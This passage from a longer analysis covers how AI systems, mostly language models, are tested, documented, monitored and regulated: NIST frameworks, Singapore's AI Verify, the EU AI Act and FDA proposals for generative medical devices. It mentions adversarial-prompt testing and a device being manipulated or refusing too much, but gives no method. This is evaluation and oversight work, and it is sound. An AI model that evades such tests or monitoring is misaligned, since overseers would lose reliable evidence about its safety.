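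Review can also fail when people rely on a system too little. The Kenyan clinicians seldom fully followed AI Consult's most serious warnings, although most of these were sound. The share of outputs that staff override is therefore weak evidence on its own of whether review works, because staff may be rejecting sound outputs.

Deployers can measure review more directly by borrowing Biro's method. They could add drafts with known errors to the normal queue, count how many of the errors staff catch, and stop the drafts before they go out. With 100 planted errors, the catch rate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. The errors should include omissions, which are the hardest to notice. Deployers could then decide how much checking each kind of document needs, much as physicians in a Utah prescribing pilot approve every prescription at first and later check only a sample. If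 staff catch only a third of the serious errors, deployers could give them more time per document, have them read the source before the draft, or stop using the model for that task.

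## Standards, records and responsibility when the model comes from a supplier

A deployer can plant errors to test how well its own staff catch mistakes, but it cannot get much of the other evidence about a language model. A hospital typically buys a note-writing product from a software company, which pays a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to use the underlying model. The developer knows what text the model was trained on, the software company wrote the system prompt, and only the hospital sees the patients.

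Hospitals also bought scoring tools from suppliers, but Epic built its tool specifically to predict sepsis, so one company could describe the data, the purpose and the test results. With a language model, this knowledge is usually spread over at least two companies, and perhaps none of them has tested the model on the hospital's task.

### How NIST extended its framework

The best-known general framework comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in January 2023. Organisations use NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* voluntarily. It sets out 72 desired outcomes under four functions:

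- Govern: decide who is responsible and what rules apply.
- Map: establish what the system is for, where it will work and whom it could harm.
- Measure: test it.
- Manage: deal with the risks, starting with the most serious, and keep watching.

One of the framework's outcomes, Measure 2.11, is that the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and records the results. It names no metric, so it applies as easily to a chatbot as to a credit score. This made the framework easy to extend, but it also means a poor test can satisfy Measure 2.11.

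NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (July 2024) extends the original framework to generative AI. It keeps all four functions, adds about 200 suggested actions, and names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
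| Confabulation | False content, confidently stated |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Includes advice on self-harm |
| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Heavy use of computing resources |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Worse performance for some groups or languages; outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, unwarranted distrust, emotional attachment |
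| Information integrity | Disinformation, and text that mixes fact with opinion |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and attacks on the system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Mainly sexual images |
| Value chain and component integration | Parts from suppliers that nobody has vetted or can trace |

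Several of these risks would hardly arise with a tool that only returns a score. Confabulation is more often called hallucination or fabrication in this field, though NIST notes an objection that both words make software sound human.

In its entry on bias, NIST cautions that calling a gap between groups a harm requires a baseline, and that people disagree about which one to use. It therefore picks examples in which someone is worse off than they would have been without any AI. A screening tool with an impact ratio of 0.7 would not clearly be such an example if the recruiters it replaced had a ratio of 0.6, although it would still fail the four-fifths rule.

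The profile's testing advice is closer to the older methods than its list of risks suggests. If a language model's output is used to produce a category or a number, the profile recommends applying measures such as demographic parity and equalised odds to that result. For the text itself, it suggests bias benchmarks such as BBQ, field tests with different groups of people, and red teaming with prompts that differ only in the group they mention. It also warns that a model's success in exams written for humans does not guarantee reliability in the same field. Bean and colleagues later found this to be true when members of the public used chatbots for medical advice.

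The profile sets no pass marks or sample sizes, and organisations choose their own tests. This may be because NIST considers the science of AI measurement "generally immature".

The framework is changing. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for risk managers, describes the four functions and Measure 2.11 as unaffected. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, illustrated with the same four functions. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order in September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with it. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that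 some agencies still write "AI". The new name alone therefore doesn't mean that NIST has turned to a different kind of system.

The generative profile refers to version 1.0's outcomes by number, so it will need revising if the successor renumbers or drops any. Three of the profile's twelve risks (harmful bias, information integrity and environmental impacts) also touch on subjects that the Action Plan recommended removing.

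### Singapore's tests and the ISO standard

Singapore's AI Verify framework shows more clearly which tests did not carry over, because it came with software to run them. IMDA launched it in 2022, combining a checklist of an organisation's procedures with technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. The technical tests worked on classifiers and on models that predict a number. The fairness test, for instance, compared error rates between groups, so it needed correct answers and a record of each person's group. At first the software could not test language models.

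The later Starter Kit starts from how language-model applications tend to fail. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* cover four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The four do not include explaining individual outputs, which was one of AI Verify's three original technical tests. The guidelines reached version 1.0 in January 2026, after a pilot with more than 30 companies and comments from over 60, according to IMDA.

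In the example test run from AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the tester connects the application, picks the data disclosure test and chooses how many prompts to send. GPT-4o judges the answers, and the software converts the result into a grade from A to E. As in red teaming, a clean result from a few prompts proves little, because the true leak rate could still be almost 6% after 50 prompts without a leak.

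The Starter Kit's main advantage for a deployer is that it tests the finished application from outside, so a hospital does not need the supplier's training data or access to the model's internals. The hospital still has to add its own test cases, since a general set of prompts won't show whether drafts leave out allergies.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, and does not test its models or applications. An auditor checks whether the organisation has an AI policy, assesses risks and impacts, divides responsibilities between itself and its suppliers and customers, and reviews its own performance. A software company can hold a certificate while its product writes poor discharge summaries, provided it has procedures for finding and correcting such faults and follows them. The certificate is some evidence that a supplier will respond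 properly to a complaint, but a buyer still needs to ask for test results and check that the certificate covers the part of the company that makes the product.

### The EU's separate rules for uses and models

The EU AI Act is binding law, and it regulates uses and models separately.

Its high-risk rules depend on what a system is for. High-risk uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, deciding admission to schools and universities, marking that affects a pupil's path, and assessing eligibility for public benefits. AI in medical devices mostly comes under a related category for regulated products. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data for bias, document it, build in logging and human oversight, and show that it meets the requirements before selling it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee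 the system, monitor it, and keep the logs for at least six months.

The rules for general-purpose models apply no matter what people use the model for. Developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also run adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These rules do not require a test of how the model ranks nurses or summarises care records.

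Both sets of rules apply when someone uses a general-purpose model for a high-risk purpose. If an employer buys a recruitment product built on a language model, the company that made the product has the developer's duties and the employer has the deployer's. If the employer instead instructs a general chatbot to rank applicants, it could take on the developer's duties itself, because Article 25 transfers them to an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A small firm could therefore become responsible for technical documentation and a conformity assessment just by writing prompts.

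The original supplier must then cooperate and provide the necessary information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. If the supplier's terms ban such uses, the employer may therefore have to meet all the duties with less of the evidence. Responsibility is less clear when a supplier advertises its assistant for every kind of office work, because the supplier arguably intended this use from the start.

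An organisation that trains a supplier's model further on its own data seldom takes on the model-level duties. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, it generally does so only if the further training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

The Commission's proposal to delay the high-risk rules has become law. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Another law firm, Cobalt, says the rules were delayed because the technical standards, the assessment arrangements and the Commission's guidelines were unfinished. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, lists the two new dates for high-risk systems.

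| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, notes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the Omnibus keeps the Act's basic approach. The Omnibus also gives a larger role to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Until December 2027, however, an EU employer can use a language model to rank applicants without any of the high-risk duties, though data protection and discrimination law still apply.

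A smaller change may help with fairness tests, which need data on group membership. Data protection law restricts the use of some of this data, such as ethnicity. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Act's limited permission to process such data for detecting bias now extends to deployers and to systems and models that are not high-risk. The conditions are strict. For example, the organisation must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and must delete the personal data once it has corrected the bias. The change doesn't require anyone to run these tests.

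### Assessing the effect on people's rights

From 2 December 2027, some deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty falls on public bodies such as councils and state schools, on private companies that provide public services, and on firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer would not have to do an assessment. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is affected, what could harm them, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong.

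The Act doesn't explain how to judge the seriousness of a risk. Alessandro Mantelero set out one method in a May 2026 ethics note, written for the Commission's research directorate and aimed at researchers who apply for EU funding. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the trade news site PPC Land, the assessor rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating combines the probability and severity of harm, the number of people affected and how hard the harm is to undo.

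The method avoids numbers and doesn't average across rights, because an average can hide a serious risk to one of them. Suppose a council rates a system's risk as low for three rights and very high for equal treatment. Scored from 1 to 4, the average would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.75, between low and medium. Mantelero also argues that assessments made under data protection law give other rights little attention, even though they are supposed to cover them.

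The note isn't official EU guidance, and Rijo points out that it doesn't take the Omnibus into account. Its approach suits generated text because it doesn't depend on a selection rate. But to judge how likely unequal treatment is, a council needs evidence, such as the results of summarising the same care records with the gender changed. Without such evidence, two councils could easily give the same product different ratings.

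### Model cards and datasheets

Most frameworks rely on written records, and the two best-known forms come from research on classifiers. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, documents of a page or two that describe a model's purpose, the uses that are out of scope, the data it was tested on and its performance for each group. A year earlier, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed datasheets, which record who collected a dataset, why and from whom, and which uses it is unsuitable for. A good model card for the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have stated that it predicted cost.

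Both documents are designed for a developer who knows the purpose and can describe the data. A language model has no single purpose, so its developer can't list the groups and error rates that matter for each use. Its training text combines a large part of the public web with licensed, purchased and machine-written material, and no one could answer a datasheet's questions about how each item was obtained.

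Developers now publish longer documents, often called system cards, that report tests of dangerous capabilities, deception and resistance to attack, usually with a few bias benchmarks. But they typically describe the training data in a paragraph or so. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic rating of how much developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Training data was among the lowest-scoring areas.

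The EU rules for general-purpose models require more, but they give different information to different groups. The public gets a summary of the training content that lists the largest sources, including the top 10% of the web domains developers collected from, by amount of text. A publisher could learn from this that its site was probably included, but the summary is much less useful to a hospital that wants to know how many clinical notes the model was trained on. Companies that build on the model get a description of its capabilities and limits, and regulators can ask for fuller documentation. The hospital has no direct right to either and depends on what the software company passes on.

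The hospital could not learn from any of these documents how often drafts omit an allergy. Someone has to write another record for the application, with the exact model version, system prompt, settings, test cases and error rates by patient group. This record would be close to an older style of model card, and it is feasible because the application, unlike the model, has a specific purpose.

### Monitoring when the output is text

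Monitoring a classifier means checking whether the people it assesses have changed and whether its predictions still match outcomes. Many organisations do the first with the population stability index (PSI), which became common in credit scoring. It compares the share of people now in each score band, aᵢ, with the share at launch, eᵢ:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

Here is the calculation for a hospital risk score with three bands.

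| Band | At launch | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 45% | −0.15 × ln(0.45/0.60) = 0.043 |
| Medium | 30% | 35% | 0.05 × ln(0.35/0.30) = 0.008 |
| High | 10% | 20% | 0.10 × ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.069 |

The total is 0.12. As a rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and anything higher a large one. But with ten bands and 200 patients in each sample, chance alone produces a value of about 0.09 on average.

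The index also doesn't show what caused the change. Patients may be sicker, or a laboratory may have started reporting a test in different units. To find out whether the score still works, the hospital has to wait for outcomes and recalculate the score's sensitivity and precision.

All of this applies equally to a language model that returns scores. When the output is text, there are no bands, but a deployer can still track several things:

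- The mix of requests. If software sorts a chatbot's questions by topic or language, the deployer can calculate a PSI for the topics.
- Simple features of the output, such as length, reading level and how often the model declines to answer.
- What people do with it: edits, rejected drafts, complaints and reported harm.
- Errors in a random sample of outputs that staff grade against the source every month.

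The first two take little effort and can show that something has changed, but a drop in average length could mean tighter writing or missing diagnoses. The graded sample comes closest to measuring what matters, but it is small. If staff check 100 summaries a month and 5% normally contain a serious omission, they would expect to find five, and finding eight could easily be due to chance.

A classifier usually stays the same until someone retrains it, so people monitoring it look mainly for changes in the world around it. With a language model, the supplier may replace the model itself. Developers usually offer both dated versions, which they eventually withdraw, and names that always point to the latest version. An application that uses such a name may start to behave differently even though its deployer has changed nothing. Gao and colleagues' results on hiring suggest that even the direction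 of bias can differ between versions.

The best protection is a fixed set of test cases. The deployer runs them several times on the current version, to learn how much the results normally vary, and then on every new version. The deployer needs to choose the cases carefully. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime, and in their first analysis accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% within three months. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all the numbers in that test were prime. The older version nearly always answered "prime" and the newer one nearly always "not prime", so neither was good at the task. The behaviour had changed, but a test with both primes and non-primes would have led to a different conclusion about ability.

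An unchanged average error rate can also hide a change. Suppose the old and new versions each omit a serious fact from 20 of 400 test summaries, but only five of those summaries are the same. The error rate is still 5%, but 15 summaries have become worse and 15 better. Staff who had learned where the old version went wrong would now be checking the wrong places.

There is little official guidance on monitoring deployed AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), which draws on three workshops and a literature review, reports repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the report shows that monitoring has no validated methods, agreed metrics or standard processes. The commentary contrasts this with the EU AI Act, which will make monitoring a legal duty for developers of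 high-risk systems. These developers may have to comply before there is agreement on what good monitoring involves.

### Who holds the evidence and who can act on it

The organisation that notices a fault is often not the one that can correct it.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and internal tests | Model developer | Model developer, by changing the training |
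| System prompt, settings and connected databases | Software company | Software company |
| Plans to replace the model | Model developer | Deployer, if it hears in time to run its tests |
| Prompts and outputs | Software company or deployer, depending on the contract | Anyone with access who can compare them with the source |
| Staff edits, complaints and outcomes | Deployer | Deployer, by changing or stopping the use; the others, if it tells them |

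Suppose doctors notice that a tool often describes women's symptoms more mildly than men's. The hospital can collect examples and stop using the tool. The software company can try a new prompt. If that fails, only the model's developer can change the model itself. The developer may never have seen the problem, because patient confidentiality often prevents the hospital from sharing the examples. It may also have little reason to retrain a model with millions of other users for one hospital.

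Contracts can close part of this gap. A deployer could ask for a fixed model version, several weeks' notice before any replacement, permission to test the product and publish the results, access to the logs, and help with investigating complaints. A large health service may get these terms, but a small school will probably have to accept the supplier's standard ones, which tend to limit the supplier's liability and restrict certain uses. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025, for example, prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, education and medicine without human review. The rule is sensible, but it makes the deployer responsible for human review, which often fails to catch errors, judging by how many the doctors in Biro's experiment let through.

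Confidentiality is also an obstacle, since a developer may not want to show its training methods to every customer. One possible solution is a system like the US Food and Drug Administration's master files, which let a supplier show information to the regulator without showing it to the company that uses the component.

Banking has gone further in holding deployers responsible for the models they buy. The US bank supervisor OCC (2026) has a framework for examiners that includes assessing the bank itself on supplier risk, testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge. A bank with only its supplier's marketing material to show would presumably do badly in such an examination.

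The division of duties is still unsettled in general guidance. Singapore's framework for AI agents, in AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, states that humans are ultimately accountable, but with three organisations involved it is difficult to decide which people are responsible. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 people, lists areas for future work that include evidence collection and the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users when something goes wrong.

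Liability law makes responsibility clearer for some kinds of harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products even if they were not careless, including when the defect comes from a later update under their control. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence once the injured person has made a plausible case, which matters when the supplier holds nearly all of it. A patient injured because of a faulty summary could benefit from these rules, although the supplier might argue that the doctor should have caught the error.

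The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not the loss of a job or a benefit. A rejected applicant would have to rely on discrimination law, and in the United States the Workday case is testing how far that law applies to the supplier as well as the employer.

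## What health regulators ask of generative models

Liability law applies after harm has occurred, but in medicine a company may also have to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease.

The FDA's usual review process suits a classifier. A company that makes a tool for spotting strokes on brain scans states that purpose, tests a fixed ("locked") version on scans with known diagnoses, and submits the results. It must apply again before making a significant change to the model, unless the FDA has already authorised a predetermined change control plan that describes the change and how the company will test it.

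The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none is generative. Innolitics, a consultancy, counts one in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes the product as combining a language model that handles the conversation with a fixed protocol, so the spokesperson and Innolitics may disagree only about what counts as generative.

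On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Formal rules may be years away. The FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance followed years later, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) by the law firm Covington.

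### Two axes of risk

The FDA would judge a product's risk by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. For example, the independence of a chatbot sold to people with diabetes who inject long-acting insulin would depend on how it responds to a week of high blood sugar readings.

| What the chatbot does | Independence |
|---|---|
| Tells the patient that morning readings have risen | Non-directive information |
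| Tells the patient to take two more units tonight | Action-directing information |
| Prepares a new prescription for a doctor to approve | Action under a clinician's supervision |
| Changes the prescription itself | Fully autonomous action |

Too much insulin can kill, so a wrong dose is serious in any of the last three rows. In the FDA's examples, advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even though it is only information, while advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Autonomous action isn't always in the top category, since prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

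The maker of a stroke classifier can settle such questions once, because the output always has the same form. The insulin chatbot might start in the first row and reach the second after five messages, so the FDA would consider how conversations realistically develop. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. The law firm Hall Render, in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), notes that patients and generalists may be less able than specialists to recognise a wrong answer, and that a tool that sends too many people to hospital also does harm, through needless treatment, anxiety and lost trust.

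Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison is only partly right. Independence affects whether anyone catches an error, but the device may make errors often or seldom at any level of independence:

P(uncaught error) = P(error) × P(nobody catches it).

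If 2% of the chatbot's doses are wrong and it acts alone, 2% of patients get a wrong dose. If a doctor approves each dose but misses two thirds of the errors, as doctors did with faulty message drafts in Biro's experiment, 1.3% of patients still get a wrong dose. Supervision would then lower the risk much less than a move from the fourth row to the third suggests.

Covington also points out that the FDA does not say how much evidence it would expect at each position, or how the positions correspond to the three existing classes of medical device, which run from low to high risk.

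### An exam followed by supervised practice

Developers can test a stroke classifier on a sample of the scans it will process, but they can't test a generative model on every message a patient might type. The FDA compares this to medical training, in which students qualify without being tested on every possible case. It is therefore considering a "competency-based" approach that starts with benchmarking, meaning standardised tests away from patients, and continues with clinical confirmation under realistic conditions.

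The FDA would choose from ten elements according to a product's purpose and risk. Innolitics gives examples of what each would test.

| Element | Examples |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Does it escalate soon enough, and without sending everyone to hospital? |
| Staying within its purpose | Can a user manipulate it, or does it refuse too much? |
| Expressing uncertainty | Is it falsely confident where the evidence is disputed? |
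| Clinical knowledge | Does it know current guidelines and drug interactions? |
| Gathering information | Does it ask follow-up questions or settle on a diagnosis too early? |
| Working with numbers | Does it adjust doses for weight and kidney function? |
| Communication | Can patients with low health literacy follow it? |
| Consistency | Does it give the same advice when the wording changes? |
| Performance across groups | Does it work for different dialects, accents and populations? |
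| Agentic tasks | Does it stop for human approval before an irreversible step? |

The developer would have to test the finished product, including its prompts and safeguards, and could not rely on a high score for the underlying model. The developer would also set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance and use graders independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer. A language model could be a grader if it met the same standard of independence. Because training data may include public benchmarks, the FDA asks whether outside organisations should keep some test data secret.

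Clinical confirmation could take five forms, which Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigour:

- running the product on past patients' data
- "shadow deployment", in which it works alongside staff but nobody sees its output
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- clinicians' assessments of how it handled real cases
- a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Not every product would need the last. Some kinds of advice have no single correct answer, so the FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel of clinicians or a "median clinician". DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA as unsure whether that clinician should be a generalist or a specialist, a choice that could decide whether the insulin chatbot passes. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA also asks about comparisons with the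 care patients would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care.

The size of such a study is another open question. Suppose a typical clinician gives dangerous advice in 2% of cases and the developer wants to show that its product is at most one percentage point worse. For a study with an 80% chance of success and a 2.5% risk of wrongly passing a product that is a full point worse, the usual formula gives about 3,100 cases each for the product and the clinicians. A benchmark can easily supply that many cases, but a study with real patients often can't.

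Commentators disagree about how new this approach is. Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. She sees a more basic omission: the FDA does not discuss how a company should specify what a generative device has to achieve, which leaves little basis for setting a pass mark. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it implies a general ability like a human's. The Chamber prefers tests of defined tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care.

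The Chamber has a point. A doctor who passes an exam can usually be expected to handle similar cases in practice, but exam scores did not predict how well patients fared with the chatbots that Bean and colleagues tested. In its proposal, the FDA partly allows for this by requiring a second stage and recognising that the clinician and device may need to be tested together. By the same reasoning, it would be better to test a product used by patients with real patients than with actors.

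### Monitoring the product and the model inside it

The FDA asks whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the product is monitored more closely afterwards. It mentions three ways to monitor: repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and checking statistically whether inputs or performance have drifted.

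Innolitics strongly supports this exchange, arguing that a study before launch measures only one version at one moment and can bankrupt a small company. It has a commercial interest here, since its business is helping such companies get products cleared. Lenz is more sceptical that the exchange will happen, because the FDA has suggested similar ones for other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them.

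Monitoring also finds rare errors slowly. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains dangerous advice and clinicians review 200 a month. The chance that a month's sample includes even one such conversation is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

After a year it is 91%. If the product handles 50,000 conversations a month, it will have given dangerous advice about 600 times by then. Closer monitoring therefore seems a reasonable substitute for evidence on common, mild errors, but the developer needs to look deliberately for rare, severe ones before launch.

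The FDA wants device manufacturers to consider monitoring the underlying language model as well as the device, because the model's developer can update it without involving them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options for handling changes, from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to prior FDA authorisation. The original benchmark results could serve as a baseline for comparison.

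Predetermined plans don't suit such updates well, because a manufacturer can't describe in advance a change that another company hasn't announced. Rerunning the tests every night, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024, would at least reveal unannounced changes. Models that keep learning from new data during use differ even more from the locked classifier. According to the Norwegian Directorate of Health, the FDA had approved no devices that use such models by November 2024.

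### Master files and agents

The FDA is considering extending its master files to language models. A model's developer could voluntarily submit a "Foundation Model Device Master File" containing confidential information about the model's training data, known failures, results for different patient groups and plans for updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications without seeing it.

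Having a file would not mean the model was approved for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product works. A classifier's maker usually trained the model itself and could submit this information directly. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medicine is a small part of their business, and a voluntary scheme may attract mainly developers with good results. Hospitals would not benefit directly, because only the FDA would read the file.

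Agentic systems plan and carry out several steps, often using other software. An agent might read a patient's laboratory results, decide that a dose is too high, change the prescription and book a follow-up test. If each of ten steps goes right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all ten go right about 90% of the time. Testing each step separately, as one would a classifier, can therefore make the system look more reliable than it is. The FDA would also test whether an agent notices when a tool fails. It asks whether fewer opportunities for human review should mean stricter requirements, but proposes no separate rules for agents.

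### The comments

The public sent the FDA more than 500 comments with competing advice by the October deadline, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Much of the disagreement is about who should keep these products safe.

Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the companies that make generative AI medical devices to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that these companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). In an earlier consultation on AI devices, hospitals had already said that manufacturers should do the monitoring, and a manufacturers' association replied that locked models might not need it (MedTech Dive).

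The hospitals' argument is strongest for changes to the model, which they cannot predict, and weaker for problems that depend on local patients or working habits. For example, the accuracy of Epic's sepsis tool varied widely between hospitals, and Epic could have found that out only with the hospitals' data. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that suppliers should make sure their products keep working, which she said they don't always do, and that hospitals should vet the products and use them responsibly.

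The Chamber, whose members include device manufacturers and model developers, supports the two axes but wants clear criteria and worked examples so that companies place similar products consistently. It also warns against sharp boundaries, because if "consider taking two more units" needed far less evidence than "take two more units", companies would change the wording instead of reducing the risk. It wants requirements to rise gradually and does not want the FDA to turn the grid into a new system of device classes.

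The Chamber also opposes treating products for patients as riskier by default. It rightly distinguishes a tool that prepares questions for the next appointment from one that changes a dose today. But participants in Bean's study made no better choices with a chatbot than without one, which gives the FDA some reason to expect more evidence when no clinician is involved.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI in medicine (AMA). In October it added a liability framework, which *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes as dividing responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses in suppliers' contracts, which can make one party pay for claims against another. Under such a clause, a hospital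 could have to pay when something goes wrong even if a regulator holds the developer responsible for testing. In June the AMA had adopted a policy that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously, which would rule out the far end of the FDA's independence axis.

### Software that device law does not reach

The FDA's proposals would apply only to products that are legally devices. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software for health professionals from that category. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support a professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software.

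The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. In the 2022 version, it expected software to offer several options. It now does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. The discussion paper does not change this policy.

Independent review is harder to guarantee with a language model than with a published formula, because the reasons a model outputs may have little to do with how it produced its recommendation. A product could therefore appear to meet the legal condition without letting the doctor independently review the basis for the recommendation.

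Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Hall Render expects that clinical documentation may fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction, and the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that the FDA doesn't typically regulate administrative software. Yet the Norwegian Directorate of Health, outlining the risks that the FDA discussed in 2024, gives the example of a summary that includes a diagnosis nobody mentioned. If other doctors copy such an error from the record, it can affect treatment for years.

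General chatbots mostly fall outside medical device regulation, because device law depends on what the maker intends rather than what users ask. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for their mental health. The American Medical Association has asked Congress for FDA review of any chatbot that diagnoses or treats mental illness, according to Medical Economics. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Stricter device rules could give makers more reason to stay just outside that space, unless the FDA also clarifies where the boundary lies.

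### Guidance from WHO, the UK and US accreditors

The World Health Organization (WHO) starts at an earlier stage than the FDA. Its guidance on large multimodal models, first published in January 2024, covers models that take in text, images or other data and produce varied output. It makes more than 40 recommendations across three stages: developing the model, providing a product or service based on it, and deploying it. The guidance therefore covers developers of general-purpose models even if they never call their models medical devices. WHO wants governments to have independent auditors examine models after large-scale release and publish the results by age, race and disability. It also suggests compensating injured patients without requiring them to prove fault. The guidance is not binding, and its value depends on whether governments have the staff to carry it out.

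NHS England, which runs the health service in England, is stricter about AI scribes than the FDA. Its April 2025 guidance distinguishes software that only transcribes speech from software that uses generative AI to summarise it. A summarising product is likely to be a medical device and needs at least Class I registration with the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The supplier and the hospital must each assess clinical safety, the hospital must assess data protection, and clinicians must check the notes.

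This distinction reflects a difference in the kinds of errors, since a summary can leave out a symptom that a full transcript would contain. But Class I is the lowest class, and manufacturers generally declare their own products compliant, so registration does not mean that anyone independent has measured how often the notes are wrong.

The MHRA plans to move much medical software into higher-risk classes, which require outside assessment. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare during 2026. It also runs the AI Airlock, where companies test difficult products under its supervision. The first round included a Philips tool that drafts the conclusion of a radiology report, and the second included an AI scribe. The Airlock lets the MHRA learn what evidence companies can feasibly provide before it writes requirements, while the FDA has asked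 for the same information in writing.

US hospitals also answer to accreditors, which can look at software that the FDA doesn't regulate. The largest, the Joint Commission, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals set up governance for AI, tell patients about its use where appropriate, protect data, assess bias, train staff, monitor quality and report safety incidents confidentially. A hospital that followed the guidance would have to check an AI scribe's notes in its own clinics. But the guidance is voluntary and sets no error rate at which a hospital should stop using a tool.

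### Utah's prescribing pilot

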